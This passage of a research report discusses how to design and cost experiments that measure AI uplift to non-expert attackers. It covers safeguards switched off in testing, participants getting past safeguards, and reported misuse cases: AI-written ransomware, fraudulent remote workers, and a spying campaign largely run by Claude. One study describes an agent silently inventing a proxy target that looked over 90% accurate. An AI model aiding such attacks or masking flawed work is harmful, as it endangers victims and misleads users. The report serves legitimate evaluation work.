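Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded requests. If all 60 participants had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. The figures cover only the AI group and one of the tasks, and nobody has repeated the trial with newer models. Still, they weaken the case for treating the 2025 result as a lasting limit on what AI can do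 for novices. They also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge, because bad advice partly caused a failure that had looked like poor manual skill.

An exercise with one combined score could not have separated these causes. Exercises with trained researchers also need separate scores for desk work and bench work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. A third score would cover interpreting results, which comes between planning and handling. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test in which AI systems interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. On the colour bench, the three scores would cover writing the program, working out from the readings why a mixture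 came out wrong, and setting up the equipment.

### Access to AI and the meaning of a null result

A *null result* is a failure to detect any difference between the groups with and without AI. Its meaning depends on the access participants had.

#### Refusals and safeguards

A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Suppose a model answers 10 of 20 requests and gets eight right. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they are left out. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they tested models alone on their long virology task, which may have made the models look less capable than they were. Lee and colleagues found that when a task involved viruses, the leading commercial models frequently refused or were blocked by outside filters. Organisers should report the number of refusals separately.

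Many developers avoid refusals by testing a version without safeguards. Anthropic mostly used such a "helpful-only" version in its human trials of Mythos 5.1 because refusals had been lowering the scores. That version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it was also more prone to some of the errors reviewers noticed. The laboratory trial with 153 novices also switched off the models' safety classifiers, filters that screen for dangerous requests.

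A null result with safeguards off is evidence about what the model can do for people of that kind. With safeguards on, it may show only that they worked during the test, and someone may later find a way around them. Uplift with safeguards off shows that the model needs them, and uplift with them on shows that they are inadequate. A developer that has to decide both matters needs both tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* took this approach with an OpenAI model, examining its abilities in biology and, separately, how well its safeguards distinguished benign requests from dangerous ones.

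Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This is worrying, although some of these participants may not have run into any safeguards. A log of blocked requests would be better evidence.

Safeguards are unlikely to block questions about a harmless proxy task such as mixing colours, so an exercise on the colour bench with safeguards on would overstate the help that a real attacker would get from the same public model.

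#### Training

Trials with people measure the model's ability and the users' skill together, as METR points out in its lessons from the laboratory trial, so a null result may come from a weak model or from poor use of it. If the AI-only arm does much better than people using the same model, poor use is the more likely explanation.

Anthropic went further in the crop exercise by giving the biologists partners who were experts in language models. This makes a null result much more convincing, because it could hardly be blamed on the users' lack of skill with AI. But such experts are often programmers, and on the colour bench a programmer would supply the expertise that the exercise is meant to leave out. The longer training suggested earlier would work better there.

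More training in using AI does not remove every difficulty. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that the model gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged, so errors survived mainly with users who did not know how to challenge it. A team stripped of expertise is meant to have this problem, so the organisers shouldn't teach it what to be suspicious of.

#### Time allowed

In the pilot that compared two Claude models on a programming task, METR found that people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. If the task had been easy enough for both groups to finish within eight hours, their final scores would have been equal and would not have shown the difference in speed. With a very short deadline, both groups might have produced nothing worth scoring.

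Organisers can guard against both by recording progress at set times. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most tests, scores kept rising for people with AI but hardly moved for people without it, which suggests that a shorter study would have found less uplift.

Giving groups different numbers of days to work can also distort comparisons between models. In Anthropic's protocol trials, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the newer Opus 4.6. Both groups had 16 hours of work, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences in conditions may explain some of the results.

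#### Model version

A null result applies only to the models that participants used. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result is an average over a changing set of models, weighted towards the older ones. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their study, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

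Adding new models during an exercise is realistic, since an attacker would use them too, but it makes the result harder to interpret. For a team stripped of expertise, it would be better to fix the model version for the whole exercise and record it with every message. If a much better model appears, organisers can test it on new cells. They should also check that the version they test resembles the one released to the public. Anthropic ran its human trials on early snapshots because the trials take a long time, and relied on automated tests to show that the snapshot for Mythos Preview was about as capable as the released model.

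### Blinding the graders and choosing them

Graders who know which groups had AI may mark their work up or down. Blinding graders is fairly easy when the work is a physical product. In the laboratory trial, participants handed in samples under random codes, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected them, and staff tested samples from both groups together. The researchers also lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial had ended. They did so before learning who had been in which group, so there is little reason to suspect that they chose the new mark to favor one group.

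Written work can reveal whether a participant used AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made answers about 38 words longer and raised the share containing step-by-step lists by 22 percentage points. Graders who notice these differences will soon guess which arm a submission came from. A standard form with a word limit helps, and so does an editor who puts every submission into the same layout. The editor should not be an expert in the missing domain, because an expert might correct a mistake without noticing. Organisers can then check the blinding with the index described earlier.

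Blinding doesn't help if graders can't recognise mistakes. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helps most where the user knows least, but one of them warned that people may only think so because they can't see errors outside their own field. A chemist grading a program would have the same problem. In the crop exercise, the plant-disease specialists noticed a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged and that a general biologist might also have missed.

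Each domain therefore needs its own graders, preferably more than one. Amazon, for example, had the science and the operations marked separately. Of three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. If Anthropic had asked only one of them, the published result would have depended on which one it asked. For the hand-over, graders should come from the field that receives the work. Programmers can judge whether they could build the program from the chemists' specification, and chemists can judge whether they could run an experiment with the finished program.

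## Checking the results against ordinary work and real incidents

Outsiders can rarely check the result of an exercise about weapons, because organisers keep much of the task and the best answers secret. Companies openly study a similar question, such as whether AI lets a marketer do an analyst's job. They already employ analysts to compare against, and they can publish the scores. Their experiments are a useful outside check on whether AI can make up for much of a specialist's advantage, and on which parts of the job it leaves undone.

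Three such experiments, all run in 2024, report enough data to calculate gap closure, the share of the specialists' lead that AI closes. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating what AI can do today.

### How much of the specialists' lead AI closed

The experiment most like a cross-domain exercise took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. A new product has to be technically feasible and has to sell, so the company normally develops ideas in small teams with members from research and development (R&D) and from the commercial side. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 791 employees who spent a day on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one R&D and one commercial employee, with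 or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts scored the 550 proposals without knowing which condition each came from.

Compared with people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, pairs without AI 0.25 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Gap closure is therefore about 1.5 (0.37 / 0.25), which at face value means that AI more than replaced the colleague from the other department.

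The figure is very imprecise, because the pairs' lead was only just distinguishable from zero. The published standard errors imply a Fieller interval from about 0.7 to more than 20. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds lowers the estimate to 1.2. A more basic problem is that a pair has an extra person as well as an extra specialty. Pairs of two R&D employees or two commercial employees would have separated the two effects. Length may also have swayed the graders, since proposals by individuals with AI averaged about 890 words, compared with 380 for individuals without it.

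The content of the proposals is better evidence about the missing specialty. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared with AI, so AI widened the range of ideas people proposed, although a commercial employee's technical idea can still be weak.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also conclude that AI can stand in for experience of product development. Employees who seldom did such work, working alone with AI, scored about as well as pairs that included somebody who did it regularly. But experience made almost no difference to the scores of people working alone without AI (those with little experience averaged −0.01 and those with more averaged 0.01), so there was hardly any gap for AI to close.

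An experiment at IG, a British financial trading company, avoided the problem of the extra person by comparing individuals. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of employees to outline and then write an article of the kind IG publishes on its website. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Ben Rand, 2026) describes the groups as 12 web analysts who wrote such articles as part of their job, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers. The researchers gave the company's AI tools to randomly chosen members of each group.

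*Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports the average scores that company executives gave the outlines on a scale of 1 to 5. Without AI, the writers averaged 3.82, the marketers 3.04 and the technologists 3.02. With AI, the marketers averaged 4.18 and the technologists 4.05, which gives closures (their gains divided by their original gaps with the writers) of about 1.5 and 1.3. The writers also improved with AI, to 4.12. Subtracting their gain of 0.30 from the other groups' gains leaves 0.84 for the marketers and 0.73 for the technologists, so most of the outsiders' improvement went beyond the help that AI gave everybody. The writers' average without AI is a fragile benchmark, though, because it comes from only six people if half of the 12 writers had AI.

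The third experiment, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, had a larger benchmark group. Management consultants at Boston Consulting Group each did two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the rest received training in the websites that programmers ordinarily consult. The benchmark group was 44 of the firm's data scientists, who did the tasks without AI. The analysis covered 487 consultants.

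On the coding task, consultants without AI scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists, and consultants with AI scored 14 points below. AI therefore closed 49/63 of the gap, or 0.78. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) describes the same result as reaching 86% of the data scientists' benchmark, which is higher because it includes the 37% that consultants managed without AI.

| Task and participants | Outsiders without AI | Outsiders with AI | Specialists without AI | Specialists with AI | Gap closure |
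|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product ideas, individuals against mixed pairs | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Article outline, marketers | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 1.5 |
| Article outline, technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 1.3 |
| Coding, consultants | −63 | −14 | 0 | Not tested | 0.78 |
| Statistics, consultants | −32 | −12 | 0 | Not tested | 0.63 |
| Prediction, consultants | −43 | −26 | 0 | Not tested | 0.40 |

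The product scores are in standard deviations, the outline scores are on the five-point scale, and the consultants' scores are in points relative to the data scientists' scores.

The closure for the prediction task is probably too low. Consultants had to build a model to predict football results, a task with no single right answer, so the researchers measured how far each consultant's predictions were from the nearest set produced by a data scientist. A data scientist's predictions are at zero distance from themselves, so the benchmark appears to be zero by construction. If the researchers had compared each data scientist only with the others, the specialists would have scored below zero too, and the gap would have been smaller.

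Unlike a cross-domain attack, the consultants' and IG employees' tasks also needed mainly one field. A software developer's skills are of little use for writing an article about investing, so these results show how well AI helps capable people do somebody else's job. They don't measure how hard it is to combine two kinds of work. The Procter & Gamble task did require two kinds, but that experiment could not separate the effect of adding a second specialty from the effect of adding a second person.

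### Outsiders near the field and far from it

When the IG employees moved from the outline to the article, AI stopped helping the technologists. Writers with AI averaged 3.96 and marketers with AI 3.92, while technologists with AI scored about half a point lower. Harvard Business Review gives the technologists' averages as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. Ben Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI, so one account may have reversed the figures, but the difference AI made was close to zero either way.

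Neither account gives the writers' average without AI, so we cannot calculate closure for the articles. If that average were 3.8, for example, the technologists' closure would be between about −0.1 and 0.1.

Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops narrowing the gap a "GenAI wall", and attribute it to both the kind of task and how far a person's own field is from the new one. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, describe a case where the gap remained. Marketers could judge the AI's draft and improve it. Technologists, who were used to writing technical documents, cut the persuasive passages, shortened the article too much for search engines and removed the calls to action. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make a draft sound more like marketing.

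Harvard Business Review adds that many technologists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions. That failure needs a different remedy from spoiling a good draft, and an AI-only arm would have helped to distinguish the two. If unedited drafts had scored 3.9, the technologists' changes were the problem, and an attacker in their position would do better to use the AI's draft unedited.

Expertise can also help people instruct an AI system. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, gave 50 professional artists and 49 other people the same image generator. The artists made more accurate copies of existing pictures and more original variations on them, although everyone could work only by typing descriptions. Closure cannot be calculated because nobody worked without AI. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, write descriptions for the same tasks. It matched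 the artists at copying and slightly outscored them on average in the creative task. People without artistic training might therefore have done better by letting GPT-4o write their descriptions.

In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), some scholars who work across two fields report the opposite of a wall, having found AI most useful in the field they knew less well. One participant learned little from AI about operations management, her main field, but felt that it was educating her in labour economics. These are opinions about helpfulness rather than scores, and they mostly concern finding out what is known, which is more like outlining an article than writing one.

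The consultants' results suggest that both views can be right, since beginners can gain more from AI while people with some skill still end up closer to the specialists. On the coding task, AI raised the score of people who had never coded from 29% to 84% of the data scientists' benchmark, and that of competent coders from 44% to 95%. The beginners gained 55 points and the competent coders 51, but AI closed 77% of the beginners' gap to the benchmark and 91% of the competent coders' gap.

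For an exercise about attackers, this makes the distance between the two fields almost as important as the AI system. Chemists who analyse their results with spreadsheets may be as close to programming as IG's marketers were to writing. If recruiters excluded those chemists, the exercise might show a barrier that many real attackers would not face.

The wall found at IG is less certain to appear in technical work. The executives were judging style and persuasion, which a newcomer can't easily test. Even a chemist gets some feedback on a program for the colour bench, by seeing whether it moves the robot arm. But technical work also needs final adjustments. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a study of people who run computer systems, reports that AI let one participant build in half a day the kind of data display that business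 analysts normally produce. Another participant estimated that AI might do 60 to 70% of a task, with the remaining adjustments still requiring expertise.

### Finished work that is wrong

That last part can decide whether an attack works, and the average scores don't show it. In the consultants' coding task, a fully correct answer required ten correct steps. Nobody without AI got all ten right, and only five people with AI did, out of 167 who submitted the task. AI closed most of the gap with data scientists in the number of correct steps, but people using it rarely got a fully correct answer. Wiles and colleagues do not report alongside this result how many data scientists got everything right, which we would need to know to judge how well AI replaced them by this standard.

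The consultants also had advantages that an attacker might lack. They received detailed advice on cleaning the data, because the task was meant to test whether they could write working code, not whether they knew what the code should do. Many had cleaned data with other software before, so they knew roughly what a correct result should look like.

After the tasks, consultants who had used ChatGPT were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident than the others that it could answer each of four questions it could not. Wiles and colleagues found no sign that people who were overconfident at the start did much worse on the tasks, though their gains were slightly smaller.

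Another study used a newer kind of AI system, an agent that writes and runs code by itself. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 30 minutes on an assignment that a large software company had used to hire data scientists. The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, from data that did not record who had left. Five of the participants were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers.

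The missing record was a trap. Without guidance, the agent made up a measure of who had probably left, then built a model to predict that measure from the same information used to create it. The model appeared more than 90% accurate but could not predict who would actually leave. Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 submitted one with this fault without noticing it.

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into 8 experts and 12 novices based on self-reported data-science skills. The novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete. The experts' work was somewhat more valid (59% against 50%), and they understood much more of what they had produced (51% against 22%). With so few people, only the broad pattern deserves attention. Participants who understood their work well finished an average of 30% of it, compared with 76% for the others, apparently because checking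 the agent left less time to finish.

We cannot calculate gap closure from this study, because every participant had AI for the main task. Participants also did two exercises without AI, but these were different tasks and cannot serve as a baseline. The study still shows how scoring can mislead, since counting finished sections would have put the novices ahead of the experts.

Four of the six experts who built a model fell into the trap, as did seven of the nine novices. One expert handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before checking it. If a full team with AI relies on the agent as heavily as a team without the specialist does, both may submit the same mistake. The small difference between their results would then reflect the specialist's haste rather than the AI's skill.

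### What attackers have that participants lack

All of these people had at most a few hours or one working day for a task, and their employers approved of the work. Real attackers may have months, money, accomplices and a strong reason to hide. Each of these factors can make AI more or less useful to them than a short exercise suggests.

#### Months to work

Much of AI's benefit to the IG employees was speed. According to Ben Rand, writing an article took 22 minutes on average with AI and 87 without it. If the technologists saved a similar amount of time, AI was useful to them even though their articles were no better. Saving an hour would help an attacker facing a deadline but make little difference to one with six months to spare.

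Given time, attackers can also learn the missing field without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's chance of success after one week is 10% without AI and 50% with it. If six months of study raise those chances to 60% and 70%, uplift falls from 40 percentage points to 10. But if people without AI get stuck and reach only 15%, while those with AI keep improving to 80%, uplift grows to 65 points. The Livermore physicists learned enough without AI to produce a credible bomb design in under three years. Zhang and colleagues' novices were closer to the second case, since those with AI kept improving while the rest hardly improved.

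People can use AI for a long time without learning from it. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others on technical questions they had to answer alone. However, they had worked for only a few hours, and BCG notes that nobody had told them there would be a test. Attackers who expected to need the knowledge might study more deliberately. To represent them, organisers could add a period of study before the task. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial with such a period, in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model.

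More time should also ease the conflict Ma and colleagues observed between finishing the work and understanding it. A group with months available can let the agent complete the work and then spend weeks checking it, but checking helps only if somebody in the group can recognise an error.

#### Money and recruits

An attacker with money can pay for a course, a consultant or better equipment, which raises what the group could do without AI and so reduces what AI adds. The Procter & Gamble results give a rough idea of the reduction. AI added 0.37 standard deviations for a person working alone but only 0.15 for a pair who already had both specialties, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Likewise, a colleague from the other department added 0.25 standard deviations for a person without AI but only 0.02 for a person with it.

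If AI helps with attacks the way it helps with product ideas, it matters most to people who cannot find a partner, and people who have it may stop looking for one. The comparison favors AI, however, because nobody had to build the products. A recruit who has done the practical work before may bring know-how that an AI system lacks.

Money can also make AI more useful. It pays for stronger models, more attempts and equipment for testing the AI's suggestions. Testing equipment would help a team that cannot spot errors just by reading the suggestions.

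#### A reason to hide

Anyone an attacker recruits could inform on them, and a consultant may become suspicious of their questions. An attacker who fears discovery may therefore be better off with an AI system that is only half as good as a specialist. Gap closure does not measure this advantage, because it compares AI with a specialist the attacker might never dare to approach.

But secrecy also makes AI harder to use well. AI companies can keep records of conversations, refuse requests and close accounts, so attackers may disguise their questions and leave out details the AI needs to give a good answer. They can avoid the company's records by running a model on their own computers, but that takes equipment and some technical skill, and the model may be weaker. Attackers also have fewer chances to show their work to someone who could point out a mistake, whereas the IG technologists could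 in principle have asked a colleague in marketing why an article needs a call to action.

#### Many attempts

Participants usually submit one piece of work, but some criminals can try many times. If AI raised the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 3%, a small exercise would almost certainly fail to detect the gain. Yet over 100 independent attempts, AI would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 95%. Over 1,000 attempts, at least one success would be nearly certain with or without AI. If the first failure would lead to arrest, only the single-attempt figures matter.

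These differences bias results in different directions, so no general correction can turn a workplace or exercise result into an estimate for attackers. Organisers can at least say what kind of attacker they have in mind. A result from people working alone for two days applies best to a lone attacker with little time. It probably overstates how much AI would help a well-funded group that can hire both kinds of expert.

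### Attackers who crossed into another field

Companies that run AI systems sometimes catch people misusing them to do work they lack the skills for, and publish an account. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its model Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or repaired the harder components without AI.

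The same report describes North Koreans who got remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. Such workers previously needed years of training.

Both cases look like cross-domain uplift. The criminals knew how to sell or deceive, and AI seems to have supplied the programming. The cases also avoid the main weakness of an exercise, because the offenders were real and had their own motives. But an incident has no comparison team that lacks both the specialty and AI. Nobody knows whether the ransomware seller would have given up without AI, bought the code from somebody else or learned to write it.

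The evidence that the expertise was missing is also indirect, because investigators see what a person typed to one AI system. Someone who asks basic questions may be ignorant or may be a competent programmer saving time, and an accomplice who does the difficult parts elsewhere would not show up in the conversation. The North Korean case has the better baseline of the two, since the earlier need for training gives some idea of what the work required before AI. But employers' interviews and the workers' methods may have changed over the same period.

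When AI does a large share of the work, that isn't evidence that its users lacked expertise. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The group had built a system to direct the model through the attack, so its members were probably skilled intruders already. AI may have helped them work faster and attack more targets rather than supplying expertise they lacked.

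Investigators would need similar care with an intruder who moves from a company's office network to the computers that control its machinery. Running a plant takes engineering knowledge that an office intruder may lack, so this is a natural place to look for AI filling the gap. But reaching those computers may take no engineering knowledge if the two networks are connected. Recognising what the equipment does and making it behave as intended are separate steps that do draw on engineering. A report should state which of these the intruder managed, and whether the knowledge came from AI, a manual or an insider.

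Incident counts can't show whether attackers succeed more often with AI unless they include failed attempts. Suppose that eight of ten successful intrusions into industrial systems involved AI. If 80 of the 100 intruders who tried had used AI, the success rate was 10% both with AI (8 of 80) and without it (2 of 20).

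## Cost, sample size and cheaper substitutes

Incident reports lack comparison groups, so anyone who wants to know how much of a gap AI closes has to pay for an exercise. Participants' time is usually the largest expense. In RAND's exercise, Mouton and colleagues allowed each member of 15 three-person cells up to 80 hours over seven weeks, which comes to up to 240 hours per cell and 3,600 hours in all.

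### How many cells are enough

The usual formula for the number of cells in each arm is:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the cells' scores and δ is the smallest difference that organisers want to detect. z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists.

The scores of RAND's mixed cells had a standard deviation of about 0.9 on a nine-point scale. To detect a one-point difference, organisers would need 2 × 2.8² × 0.9² / 1² = 12.7 cells per arm, so 13. At 240 hours per cell, each arm takes 3,120 hours. Three arms (stripped teams with and without AI, and full teams without it) take 9,360 hours, and a fourth arm of full teams with AI brings the total to 12,480.

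More ambitious aims cost much more:

| Aim | Cells per arm | Arms | Participant hours | Pay at $50 an hour | Pay at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an uplift of 1 point | 13 | 3 | 9,360 | $468,000 | $1.4 million |
| The same, with a fourth arm | 13 | 4 | 12,480 | $624,000 | $1.9 million |
| Detect an uplift of 1 point with 95% power | 22 | 3 | 15,840 | $792,000 | $2.4 million |
| Detect a contrast of 1 point | 26 | 4 | 24,960 | $1.2 million | $3.7 million |
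| Detect an uplift of half a point | 51 | 3 | 36,720 | $1.8 million | $5.5 million |

A fourth arm of 13 cells gives only a rough estimate of the difference between how much stripped teams and full teams gain from AI. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.4 in the earlier worked example would take 159 cells per arm, or about 153,000 hours.

That example also shows how precise the results are on the cheapest budget, because it assumed standard errors of 0.25, which is what 13 cells give (0.9/√13). Its interval for gap closure ran from 0.2 to 0.8. RAND's own exercise was even less sensitive. It had four mixed cells without AI and eight with it, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more.

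The figure of 13 cells per arm is uncertain. An exact calculation for such small groups gives 14. A larger uncertainty comes from the standard deviation, which, when estimated from 12 cells, has a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 1.53. That range corresponds to anything from 7 to 37 cells per arm. Organisers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong sample size by recalculating it halfway through from the spread of all the scores, without finding out which arm each score came from.

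Organisers can also save money without losing much precision. Mouton and colleagues suggested standardising the teams' skills, and a pretest achieves part of this. If pretest scores correlate at 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the variance, so each arm would need 10 cells instead of 13. Over three arms, that would save 2,160 hours.

Another way to economise is to run fewer full teams. In the worked example, cutting them from 13 cells to 7 saves 1,440 hours of the people who are hardest to recruit, and raises the standard error of gap closure only from 0.15 to 0.16. The cut makes less sense if AI closes nearly the whole gap, because the full teams' average then affects the estimate as much as the average of the stripped teams with AI.

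### Pay, graders and premises

The two hourly rates in the table are for software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR cut its participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50. They believe the lower rate affected who took part, as did the reluctance to work without AI described earlier. Low pay may therefore bias the sample. The people most likely to stay away are those with well-paid work elsewhere, who could include the programmers a full team needs.

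Three arms of 13 cells need 117 people. At Amazon's rate of one usable participant for every 13 invitations, recruiters would have to approach about 1,500. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon asked people for a day or two and this exercise would take 80 hours.

Expert grading adds relatively little to the total hours. RAND used eight expert graders for each plan, so 39 plans would need 312 reviews. If each review takes three hours (an invented figure), grading would take 936 hours, a tenth of the participants' time. Panels of four, as Amazon used, would halve this but make the scores noisier.

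Working on secure premises can take a lot of time as well as money. RAND kept all research on a protected network and built its own chat interface, but it used no classified information and nobody needed a security clearance. If a similar site had room for six cells at once, thirty-nine cells would need seven rounds of seven weeks each. That is almost a year, during which developers would probably release several new models. Every round would need to include cells from every arm, or the comparison would partly reflect when each arm worked. A harmless task such as the colour bench avoids most of the delay and expense of security.

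Developers also have to repeat the exercise as models improve. Gupta and colleagues cite the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's point that frequent human red teaming takes a lot of resources. At 9,360 hours per exercise, testing five successive models would take 46,800 hours.

### What each design adds

A stripped team's particular expense is finding people who are good at one field and ignorant of the other. A firewall's is keeping knowledge out and checking whether it got in. The following invented figures give a sense of proportion for 39 cells:

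- For stripped teams, recruiters test four applicants for every place and spend two hours on each.
- For a firewall, staff spend two hours testing what each of the 117 participants knows.
- Each cell sends 20 requests, and answering and checking one takes staff an hour and a half.
- Two coders spend 15 hours each looking for leaks in the work of each of the 26 restricted cells.
- Four yardstick cells (people who really lack the missing skill) do the task without AI.

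| Extra work | Stripped team, hours | Firewall, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Testing applicants or participants | 936 | 234 |
| Request channel | 0 | 1,170 |
| Leak audit | 0 | 780 |
| Yardstick cells | 0 | 960 |
| Total | 936 | 3,144 |

On these assumptions, the stripped team takes fewer hours unless recruiters have to test more than about 13 applicants per place. The difference shrinks to roughly 1,000 hours if stripped teams also need a request channel, as they would if staff had to run the colour bench for them.

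The table leaves out the cost of two other things a firewall requires: a place for participants to work away from colleagues who know the missing field, and record-keeping. The Livermore physicists spent a sixth of their time on the final report alone, by the lower of the two published estimates. If record-keeping took the same share of the restricted cells' 6,240 hours, it would take up 1,040 of them.

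A firewall can still be the better choice when people with only one of the skills are very rare, or when the organisers already employ suitable experts. But the organisers still have to screen participants, because the yardstick group must actually lack the missing skill.

### Shorter tasks and old comparison groups

The most obvious saving is to shorten the task. If cells work for eight hours instead of 80, the total for the basic three-arm exercise falls from 9,360 hours to 936.

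The difference between arms will probably shrink too, since people have less time to benefit from AI, and halving the difference quadruples the number of cells needed. At a tenth of the price per cell, organisers can afford ten times as many, so a short module is cheaper as long as the effect stays above 1/√10, or 32%, of its former size. If grading each plan still takes a total of 24 hours of graders' time, that threshold rises to about 43%. Recruiters would also have to find up to ten times as many people.

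Short modules work well for testing a self-contained step, such as getting the robot arm to move. They are a poor test of whether a team can carry its own work from one step to the next, or whether people would learn the missing field over several weeks.

Measuring how long a module takes has also become harder. When developers ran several AI agents at once, Becker and colleagues could not reliably measure the time spent on a task. In its later pilot with a fixed programming task, METR counted eight hours of active human work, which excludes time when only the AI is working. Comparing two models, as that pilot did, means organisers don't need to find people willing to work without AI, but it does not measure gap closure.

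Reusing old comparison groups saves even more hours when organisers test a series of models. The results of stripped and full teams without AI do not depend on the model being tested, so in principle organisers can run those teams once. Each new model then needs only 13 more teams, and testing five models takes 21,840 hours instead of 46,800.

However, the old groups become less comparable over time because search engines change, recruits differ from year to year, and graders become stricter or more lenient. Graders can correct for their own drift by marking some old plans again, mixed in with the new ones. Checking whether the recruits have changed is harder, because four new cells without AI would take 960 hours and could reliably detect only a shift of about 1.4 points or more, which is larger than the uplift the exercise is designed to find. Reuse also repeats any chance error in the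 original scores. If the stripped teams happened to score half a point too low, every later model would look half a point more helpful than it is.

Old conversations are reusable as well. The reanalysis of the eight-week laboratory trial by Rodriguez and colleagues needed no new participants. Organisers could also send past participants' questions to each new model, which would preserve the vague and badly worded requests that real novices write. But only the first question in each conversation is a fair test. Participants wrote their later questions in response to the old model's answers, and nobody knows what they would have asked after better ones.

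### AI graders

In RAND's format, replacing every grader with an AI system would save no more than about a tenth of the labour. AI graders are more attractive for short modules, where marking a plan can take as long as writing it.

The reliability of AI graders seems to depend on what they have to judge. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built one that uses automatically generated marking schemes to grade attempts to replicate scientific papers. Its scores have little noise and agree with people's assessments of quality. Less structured work is harder for them to grade. METR's latest review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*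 (2026).

An AI grader can check some aspects of a plan that combines two fields, such as whether units match or a program runs, but whether an unusual plan would work in practice is a matter of judgment. On the colour bench, a sensor can measure the final colour, so no grader is needed.

Bias in an AI grader is a greater danger than noise, because adding cells does not reduce it. If the grader gives 0.3 points too much to work written in the style of an AI system, measured uplift will be up to 0.3 points too high. Human experts should therefore mark a random sample from every arm, so that analysts can check whether the AI grader inflates scores more in one arm than in another.

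### Language models in place of participants

The cheapest substitute replaces the human participants with a language model. Organisers tell the model to play a chemist who cannot program and have it work with the AI system under test. They can run a thousand such conversations for less than the cost of a few cells of human participants.

This method is a knowledge firewall applied to a language model, and it has the same weakness. The model playing the chemist can program, and that ability can influence its questions even if it writes no code. It may also exaggerate the chemist's ignorance and fail to understand things that any working chemist would know. A thousand conversations would give a very precise average, but for a simulated user who differs from a real chemist.

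Using a small, weak model as the chemist is closer to a team that is missing a specialty, because the model really lacks that knowledge, but it will probably be weak at chemistry too.

Organisers should therefore test simulated novices against real ones before relying on them. A demanding check is to compare them with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which real novices with AI scored only about half as high as the best model alone on a molecular biology test. Simulated novices who match the model's score on that test have not reproduced the mistakes that held real novices back. A simulation that passes may still fail on another task, so organisers would need some groups of real participants for each new kind of work.

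#### ReproBAIT: withholding information from AI agents

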